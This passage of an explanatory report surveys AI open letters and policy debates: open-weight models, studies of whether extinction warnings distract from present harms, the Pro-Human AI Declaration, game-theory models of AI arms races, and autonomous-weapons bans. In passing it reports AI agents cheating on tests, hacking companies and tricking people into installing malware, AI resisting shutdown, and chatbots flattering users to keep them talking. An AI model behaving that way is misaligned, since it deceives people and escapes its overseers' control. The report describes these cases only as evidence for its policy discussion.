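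Companies made a similar case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. It concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The companies expect these models to lower prices, free customers from dependence on a single supplier and give people defending against cyberattacks tools as good as the attackers have. OpenAI, Google and Meta signed, but Anthropic didn't. It published its own position three days later, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Amodei warned that people could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights.

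Both letters rely on a comparison with open-source software, where many users can find a flaw and the maintainers can then fix it. The comparison works less well for fixing flaws than for finding them. If a released model is good at designing pathogens, its developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the dangerous one can keep it. Microsoft and the other signatories admit that developers can't control weights once they are released. Their best reply is that relying on a few closed models is dangerous too, partly because it leads to the concentration of power that Gebru and her co-authors complained about.

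### Does reading about extinction make people care less about bias?

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the distraction claim with three online experiments in 2024:

- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 participants from the United States.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain.
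- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 from the United States.

They recruited all 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. Nobody took part twice.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

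Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential risk differed from those of the control group. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested.

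| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
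| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. Of the seven differences in ratings for immediate harm in the table, six are increases, mostly small, and one is a decrease. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harm, these ratings should have fallen.

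The fall is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2, whose p-value is just above the usual 0.05 threshold. It deserves some attention because it is the result to expect if the distraction claim is true. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none were true, about three would pass an unadjusted 5% test by chance. Study 3 was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one per category. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2 but not a small one.

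In Study 3, participants thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Perhaps they couldn't express on a ten-point scale how much worse extinction would be than a biased hiring decision, or perhaps they didn't take the question literally.

The experiments tested a single sitting with five headlines, not months of news coverage. Participants could also rate every harm a ten, whereas a committee has time to hold hearings on only some harms. Hoes concluded cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

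### Legislators and funders

The experiments didn't cover the people whose attention matters most to the complaint. What evidence there is about them points in different directions.

President Biden's executive order on AI came in October 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, and dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. At the British summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk were about catastrophic dangers, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other national and international processes were better suited to present harms. If those processes don't get enough attention, the summit's focus is a good example of distraction rather than a sensible division of labour.

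A House of Lords committee concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article criticizes both sides of the debate for neglecting poorer countries such as Kenya, where disinformation was a serious problem before chatbots existed.

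Funding for work on present harms also continued. Surman (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, told US senators that Mozilla and nine other foundations had joined Vice President Kamala Harris in announcing $200 million for AI work in the public interest. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021. It gave DAIR another $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a few months after DAIR replied to the pause letter.

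None of this settles whether the warnings distracted from present harms, because interest in every aspect of AI rose after ChatGPT came out. The distraction claim is about how much more attention present harms would have received without the warnings. Attention to those harms could have grown even as their share of the total shrank.

The distinction between long-term risks and present harms has also become harder to apply. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September, state lawmakers justified their concern with reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. In 2014 such actions would have counted as a long-term risk, but the hacked companies would call them a present harm.

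### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Campaigners worried about superintelligence have had a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings of extinction had not kept the public engaged, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and the results supported focusing on closer harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health.

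In early January 2026, about 90 people met at a hotel in New Orleans to agree on a common position. They included union representatives, religious leaders, progressive organisers and allies of President Trump, and they didn't know who else was coming until they arrived. The Future of Life Institute had invited technology executives to its 2017 Asilomar conference but deliberately excluded them this time, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which retells a report by The Verge.

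The institute published the declaration on 4 March. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, lists among its supporters Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. Bengio and Russell also signed. According to the declaration's page, 908 people and 313 organisations support it.

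Seven of the 33 principles are about keeping people in charge. They include off-switches for powerful systems, a ban on designs that can copy themselves or resist shutdown, and a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Most of the others concern companies and their products:

- Governments should prevent AI monopolies and refuse to bail out AI companies.
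- Companies should test chatbots before release, as drug makers test drugs, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts.
- Companies should label AI content that people could mistake for human work, and AI systems should not pose as people or cause addiction.
- AI systems should not have legal personhood.
- Developers should be liable for defects, and executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

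Several of these, especially the labels and the liability, match what Gebru and her co-authors asked for in 2023. That same year, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, compared talk of AI extinction to a ghost story used to hijack attention. In 2026 she endorsed a text that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. She may not have changed her mind about extinction, but her signature shows that people can disagree about the danger and still want many of the same rules. A liability law, for example, could apply both to a chatbot that harms a child and to an agent that breaks into a company.

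The public seems to support rules on present harms and rules on long-term risks about equally. In a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI, 72% wanted companies to be legally responsible for harms, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe. The organisers have an interest in these results, and few people would oppose protecting children from manipulation.

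One supporter, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles and added its own statement. It wanted work to be central to AI policy, with stronger bargaining rights, a voice for workers in AI research and protection from discrimination, which the 33 principles leave out. Like DAIR, it also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

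Some of the principles may conflict in practice. Open-weight models are one way to prevent monopolies, but nobody can switch off every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The declaration also doesn't rank its 33 demands. Tegmark and Bannon can both sign such a list, but a legislator with time for only one bill still has to choose between addressing superintelligence and addressing chatbots for children.

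## What do the statements mean by an arms race, and does the argument hold?

In their 2014 article in The Independent, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek called recent AI successes symptoms of "an IT arms race fuelled by unprecedented investments". They meant competition between companies. Their examples were self-driving cars, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the digital assistants made by Apple, Google and Microsoft. They gave no figures for the investments, and they didn't claim that the competition was itself a danger. Later signatories made that claim, arguing that developers afraid of losing will cut corners on safety.

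### How much money is involved?

The phrase "arms race" was already common in the business press. Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, reported that Google had just paid $400–500 million for DeepMind, which had about 50 employees and no product to sell. *Get smart* (2014), a newspaper report from May, put IBM's spending on its *Jeopardy!* computer at more than $1 billion and described Facebook and Google competing to hire the field's best-known scientists.

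The table shows the big technology companies' capital spending, much of which goes on data centres, because nobody published a total for AI spending in 2014. The older figures come from The Register's *Google spends in three months on data centers* (2014) and the newer ones from Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*.

| Company | One quarter, early 2014 | Third quarter of 2026 | Increase |
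|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $0.88 billion | $77.3 billion | 88-fold |
| Google (now Alphabet) | $2.35 billion | $51.4 billion | 22-fold |
| Microsoft | $1.7 billion | $45.2 billion | 27-fold |
| Total | $4.9 billion | $173.9 billion | 35-fold |

Inflation accounts for little of this. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's spending also covers warehouses and most of the 2014 data centres had nothing to do with AI. If anything, AI spending has grown faster than the figures in the table. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, the capital spending of five large companies has grown by about 70% a year since early 2023 and would reach $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued.

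Anthropic has committed to spending even more than any of these companies spends in a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, found commitments of about $895.4 billion in the company's stock-market filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. But the payments run until 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. That averages $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

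For the statements' argument to hold, an arms race must mean competition that pushes each side to spend more or move faster than it would choose to alone. High spending doesn't prove that this is happening, because companies also build data centres to meet customers' demand for computing power. Anthropic, for example, spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity in that quarter because demand exceeded its supply.

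Other evidence looks more like rivalry. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 and were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in April 2026 that Meta had no "very precise plan" for how each of its AI products would grow, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. He defended higher spending in the same call.

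Unlike rival armies, the competitors also depend on one another. Anthropic's largest suppliers include Google, Amazon and the AI arm of SpaceX, all of which build competing models.

### Three races with one name

The texts use "race" for three different competitions:

- **Between companies.** OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others compete for customers, staff and the lead in capability. The 2014 article and the 2023 pause letter are about this race.
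- **Between countries.** Governments, above all those of the United States and China, want their own developers to lead because they expect AI to bring economic and strategic power.
- **Between armies.** Military forces compete to field weapons that use AI, which was the subject of the July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons.

The races affect one another, since a company can ask for lighter rules at home by pointing to a foreign competitor. But a national government can pass a law that binds every company on its territory, and no authority has that power over the United States and China. Evidence about one race may also be of little use in judging another. For example, the spending in the table is almost all civilian, so it doesn't show how fast armies are buying autonomous weapons.

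A race between countries may do the most damage by limiting what researchers can learn from each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such a race would leave less time and money for alignment, make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on safety, and encourage secrecy, which would hinder public debate about the risks. Officials might then accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

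### When does it pay to race?

Game theory offers two explanations for why a developer would hurry towards something it considers dangerous, and they call for different remedies.

Suppose two developers, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 100. Each can race or hold back to make its system safe. Racing risks a disaster that would leave both with nothing. If both hold back, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, worth 50 on average. If only one races, it wins unless there is a disaster, and the other gets nothing. If both race, each again has an even chance, but a disaster is more likely than if only one races.

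In the first table, the chance of disaster is 20% if one developer races and 40% if both do. A's average payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, 0 | 30, 30 |

If B holds back, A gets 80 by racing and 50 by holding back. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and nothing by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race. They end up with 30 each, although they could have had 50 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pattern in safety testing. One company shortens its tests, the others follow, and all of them end up with less safety than they wanted and roughly the same places in the race.

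In the second table, the danger is 60% if one developer races and 80% if both do. Nothing else has changed.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, 0 | 10, 10 |

A still prefers to race if B races. But if B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. This is an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so.

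In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise isn't enough, and neither is an inspector who confirms that B has kept it. Once A knows that B is holding back, A gains 30 by racing. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty worth more than 30. In the assurance game, the inspector may be enough, because A has no reason to cheat a partner who is keeping the agreement. (If the two developers play many times, inspection can help in a prisoner's dilemma as well, because each can punish the other later. That works badly if the first winner takes everything.)

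The tables differ only in the level of danger. Holding back together becomes better than racing alone once a lone racer faces more than a 50% chance of disaster. A 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reaches a similar conclusion: racing can continue indefinitely when risk is low, but not when it is high. So people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about whether companies need policing or only reassurance. Developers act on the danger they believe in, so if both think the first table is right, they will race even if the second is actually correct.

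The tables also leave out the harm to everyone else. A company might sensibly accept a 20% chance of disaster if it were risking only its own future, but in the scenarios these letters describe, other people would die.

### The Asilomar Principles

In January 2017, the more than 100 researchers and other experts at the Asilomar conference agreed on 23 principles for AI, two of which concern races. The "Race Avoidance" principle reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The "AI Arms Race" principle is to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The drafters therefore separated the race between developers from the military one, which many later writers haven't done.

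By September 2024, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people had signed. They included Hawking, Russell, Bengio, LeCun and Yudkowsky, as well as Hassabis, Sutskever, Amodei and Musk, who have led competing companies. When they signed, Hassabis ran DeepMind, and Sutskever and Amodei worked at OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI.

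That doesn't show they signed in bad faith. The principle specifies no safety standards, no way of checking and no penalty, so it could help only if developers were in something like the assurance game and trusted each other without inspection. It also contains no commitment to go slowly or stay out of the competition. Someone could sign it, start a rival company and claim, perhaps correctly, to be raising the industry's standards.

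### "Racing to the precipice"

The best-known mathematical version of the argument is slightly older than the 2014 article. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- *μ* measures how much capability matters. If it's small, a team can gain more by taking risks than by being good at the work.
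- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. No other team finishes, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

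#### A worked case

In an example with two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both have chosen the same *s*, and one considers lowering it by 0.01.

When a team cuts its safety level *s* by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. With *e* = 1, winning is worth *s* more than losing, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But the team would have won half the time without the cut, and the chance of disaster in those wins is now 0.01 higher, so it loses 0.01 × ½ = 0.005. Cutting safety therefore benefits the team as long as *s* is above 0.5. Both teams keep cutting until *s* reaches 0.5, where neither gains by going further and the chance of disaster is 50%.

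The general formula for this case is *s* = *μ* / (*en*), with a maximum of 1. The race leaves both teams worse off. The formula for average payoffs in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each team 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

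| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

**More teams** raise the danger in every column. With five teams instead of two, a team that didn't cut safety would win only a fifth of the time, so it loses 0.002 by cutting safety by 0.01, instead of 0.005. The gain from cutting safety is the same with five teams as with two.

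More enmity between teams raises the danger because it makes losing worse. At an enmity of 0.5, a team gets half the value of a rival's success, and two ignorant teams have no reason to cut safety.

**More knowledge** can, surprisingly, increase the danger. Suppose two hostile teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, and both know it. The weaker team will drop its precautions altogether, because it has nothing to lose. To stay ahead, the leader must then lower its safety level to 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. If the capabilities were 0.9 and 0.2, the leader could choose 0.7. Close races are dangerous when the teams know they are close, since a team that doesn't know can't react. Knowing only one's own capability also does harm, but for a different reason. With two hostile teams, the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of 0.5, which is what every team chooses when none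 knows any team's capability, and all less capable teams choose a lower level.

Extra teams generally make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

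#### How much depends on the assumptions?

The percentages in the table are results from a model, not forecasts. The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that a team with complete precautions never does. The second assumption is generous, because nobody yet knows how to achieve complete safety, as the research agendas discussed earlier show.

The model also treats safety only as a disadvantage to developers. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that a system may need some safety just to work in the real world, which would give developers a selfish reason to provide it. For example, if the first 0.4 of safety made a product better, no team would go below 0.4. The same reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

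Who suffers from a disaster matters too. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a later model of an AI race, the risk falls only on the team that ignored safety, as when a company ruins its own product. In Armstrong's model everyone loses, whoever caused the disaster, which fits the disasters that signatories fear. But he and his co-authors assumed that only the first team to finish can cause one. A company in third place could also release something dangerous, which is another reason to worry about large numbers of developers.

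The result about knowledge is the easiest to misuse. It concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, and doesn't show that inspections are a bad idea. In the assurance game, A needs to know whether B is holding back. Armstrong and his colleagues also warned that secrecy can get in the way of trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace, which is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result. Their firms can react to each other over time, which seems closer to how companies behave than the single choice Armstrong's teams make. The case for keeping rivals ignorant therefore looks weak.

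### How much faster does a race go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate how racing affects the time between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three had to keep to the same pace, chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

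The companies have two reasons to go too fast. Each hopes to win the commercial prize, and each bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Gan measured how much each reason matters by removing them one at a time. The result depends on which is removed first, but on average the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk. If the starting danger is 25% instead of 75%, the prize accounts for 44%.

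Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the strength of the prize's pull to make companies race at that speed. The model can therefore show how strong the pull would have to be, but not that real companies feel it. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no pull, however strong, produces the assumed pace.

Gan agrees with Armstrong's 2013 model that more competitors make each one race harder, at least if the total danger doesn't depend on how many there are. The two differ over openness, which in Armstrong's model means learning how strong rivals are and in Gan's means sharing the discoveries that make them strong. Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Real companies publish late and withhold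 a good deal, so they would get only part of that benefit.

### Do people behave as the models predict?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Every unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

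The researchers had registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. Players facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a test of each person's attitude to risk did not predict who would play unsafely.

The clearest other pattern they found was imitation. In one of their fuller statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, as the title suggests, but that result is weaker. It passes the usual 5% threshold in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113).

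The researchers found these patterns after the fact, so another experiment should check them. The risk in the game was also private, so a reckless player couldn't hurt a careful one, and playing a few rounds on a screen is very different from running a company. Still, the imitation matters for the two payoff tables. In a pure prisoner's dilemma, players have no reason to care what the opponent did last time unless they expect it to affect the future, so people who answer caution with caution are easier to reassure than those players would be.

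### Does competition also reward safety?

Companies have commercial reasons to be careful. Customers don't want software that deletes their files, and a scandal can bring lawsuits and new rules. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that market demand or fear of regulation may give companies a profit motive to make AI safe, but argues that fierce competition can distort their calculations. The paper quotes OpenAI's charter, which expresses concern about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

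But the market mainly rewards the kinds of safety that customers notice and care about. If a model helped a stranger make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people other than the buyer. And the threat of losing customers afterwards wouldn't deter a company from risking a catastrophe that ruins everyone.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 experts, who could revise their answers after reading each other's comments. One considered competition a major reason why chatbots tell people whatever will keep them talking, an example of how customers sometimes reward the wrong behavior. Another thought there were "very easy things" the industry could do to make the race less intense, which suggests that at least some of the problem comes from a lack of coordination rather than the cost of safety.

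#### Has rivalry shortened testing?

The most direct evidence is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI gave testers only days to evaluate its new o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. Sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. They also described the tests as less thorough. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

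This is what the race argument predicts, and the people involved gave rivalry as the reason. But the evidence compares only two models from one company and relies on anonymous accounts. Part of the reduction in testing time could be harmless, because testers can automate work they once did by hand, and experience with one model helps with the next. A better study would follow several companies for years and check whether they shorten their testing when a competitor is about to release something. It would also measure what the tests find, because six months of testing could miss a fault that a better test would catch in a day.

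### Can talk of a race start one?

In 2018, the philosopher Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued that describing AI development as a race is risky even if no race exists. Governments and companies that believe they are in a race may skimp on safety, treat foreign researchers as opponents and leave no time to discuss what AI should be for.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre made a different criticism in 2021, arguing that military competition over AI didn't meet the usual definition of an arms race because AI accounted for only a small part of defence spending. He also thought the comparison misleading because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. But he shared much of the warning behind the phrase, and worried that militaries would cut short their testing to get systems into use before their rivals.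 The huge company budgets of 2026 don't contradict his argument, because it was about military spending.

The payoff tables show when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides race whatever anyone calls the situation. In the assurance game, A holds back only if it thinks B probably will too. If A puts that chance at 60%, holding back is worth 30 on average and racing is worth 28. If a speech about an all-out race lowers A's estimate to 40%, holding back is worth 20 and racing is worth 22. A then starts to race, B sees this and follows, and the speech has helped cause the race it described.

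An open letter that warns of a race could have the same effect. Companies can also use the word "race" as an excuse, and one expert in the 2026 survey thought that race dynamics were adding to the lobbying for deregulation. But keeping quiet wouldn't make developers trust each other, and nobody can negotiate an end to a race without mentioning it. The effect of a letter depends largely on what else it contains. If it only states that everyone is racing, it gives each developer a reason to hurry. If people inside the competing companies sign a statement that they would slow down if the others did, each company learns something about the others that makes holding back less risky.

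## What did AI researchers ask for on autonomous weapons?

The research letter of January 2015 asked only for more research. Six months later, some of the same people asked governments to ban a type of autonomous weapon that barely existed, so that armies would never start competing to build it.

### The July 2015 letter

The letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH (2015). He and Toby Walsh announced it on 28 July at IJCAI, an AI conference held that year in Buenos Aires. A day later, over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed it, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). The total had reached 34,378 by May 2026.

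The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". This would include an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description and kills them, but not a cruise missile or a drone whose pilot chooses every target.

The signatories asked for a ban only on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", not on all autonomous weapons. The word "offensive" presumably exempts defensive systems, such as a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. The signatories didn't define "meaningful human control". Someone who studies the evidence before approving each strike surely has it, but someone who has only ten seconds to press an "approve" button may not.

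The researchers' main argument was that autonomous weapons would spread widely. Unlike nuclear weapons, they don't need expensive, hard-to-get materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. If any major power pushed ahead, the researchers thought, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable", and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Sooner or later the weapons would reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators, and also warlords who want to kill a particular ethnic group.

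The signatories' point about cost is stronger than their point about inevitability. Small drones are cheap, and copying software costs almost nothing. But they gave no reason why one country's programme must set off all the others. Whether it did would depend on how well the weapons worked.

One objection to their proposed ban is that if the parts are so cheap and easy to buy, a terrorist group could build these weapons even if every army obeyed it. The best reply is that armies pay for the testing and mass production that make a weapon reliable and plentiful. Few armed groups design their own rifles, and the Kalashnikov was a Soviet army project. If so, a ban would slow the spread of autonomous weapons without stopping it.

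### Are they like chemical weapons?

The signatories compared themselves to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building weapons. Chemists and biologists had supported the treaties that "successfully prohibited" chemical and biological weapons. The signatories feared that AI weapons would tarnish their field and cause a public backlash against its useful applications.

"Successfully" overstates what the ban on chemical weapons has achieved. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* reports that in 2024 the General Assembly condemned the use of chemical weapons since 2012 in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the United Kingdom. Inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 of Syria's declared production facilities but still couldn't confirm that its declaration was complete. The ban has led to the destruction of many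 weapons and made their use shameful, but some governments have violated it.

A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than one on chemical weapons. Inspectors can visit a chemical weapons factory, whereas a software update might turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. Armies also have more to lose by giving up autonomy, because it lets a drone keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link. The organisers later retreated from the comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) describes these weapons as "quite different from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons" and warns that the world lacks the technical tools to manage an arms race in them.

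Blinding lasers, which the 2015 letter also mentions, are a closer match in that governments banned them through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. But lasers designed to blind people are a narrow class of weapon that armies could easily do without.

### From a request to a promise

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries, including Musk and DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, signed the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). They told the states in the convention that they felt "especially responsible" because others could turn their technology into weapons. They welcomed a new group of government experts on autonomous weapons and urged it to find ways to prevent an arms race.

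Fortune (2017) reported that the accompanying press release called for an international ban, while the letter was more cautious. The signatures alone therefore don't show that all 116 founders supported a ban.

Signatories of the 2018 pledge called on governments to pass laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Since those laws didn't exist, they themselves also promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. They argued on moral grounds that no machine should take a decision to kill for which nobody is to blame, and on practical grounds that the weapons would destabilise every country. When the pledge was launched on 18 July, the Future of Life Institute (2018) listed over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories, including Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Russell and Bengio.

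People who sign a request to governments have nothing further to do, and if a government agrees, its law binds everyone. A pledge takes effect at once without any government's consent, but it binds only those who make it, so if one company refuses to build a weapon, the army can go to another. Colleagues and journalists can hold signatories to a pledge, but only if they can tell what would break it. In 2018 "support" probably brought to mind an engineer working on a weapon. It's much less clear whether a company supports autonomous weapons when it sells an army a general-purpose AI model that can write emails, plan logistics or help choose targets.

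### Objections to a ban

Autonomous weapons are difficult to define because autonomy depends on what a weapon does, not what it looks like. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that not all military drones are autonomous and that some autonomous weapons don't use AI. Some worrying systems fall outside the definition. The Israeli army reportedly used two programs, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify suspected targets in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against confusing these with autonomous weapons, because they help select targets but don't carry out attacks. But people can get used to approving whatever a program suggests, in which case the human decision is mostly a formality.

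The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. The exact boundary of the prohibition would then matter less, because a weapon just outside it would still face limits. The proposal doesn't help with a program like Lavender, which would need its own rules.

The hardest problem with a ban is probably verifying that governments comply. Even after an attack, public information often doesn't show how much people were involved. A treaty could require armies to record who approved each strike, but they would hold the records themselves and have strong reasons to keep them secret. Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that it may still stop most governments from buying the weapons openly, even if some break it in secret.

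Some people object that a ban could lead to more deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines, which don't panic or take revenge, might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. The 2015 signatories replied that AI can make battlefields safer without new tools for killing, and that weapons that reduce an army's own casualties make it easier to go to war.

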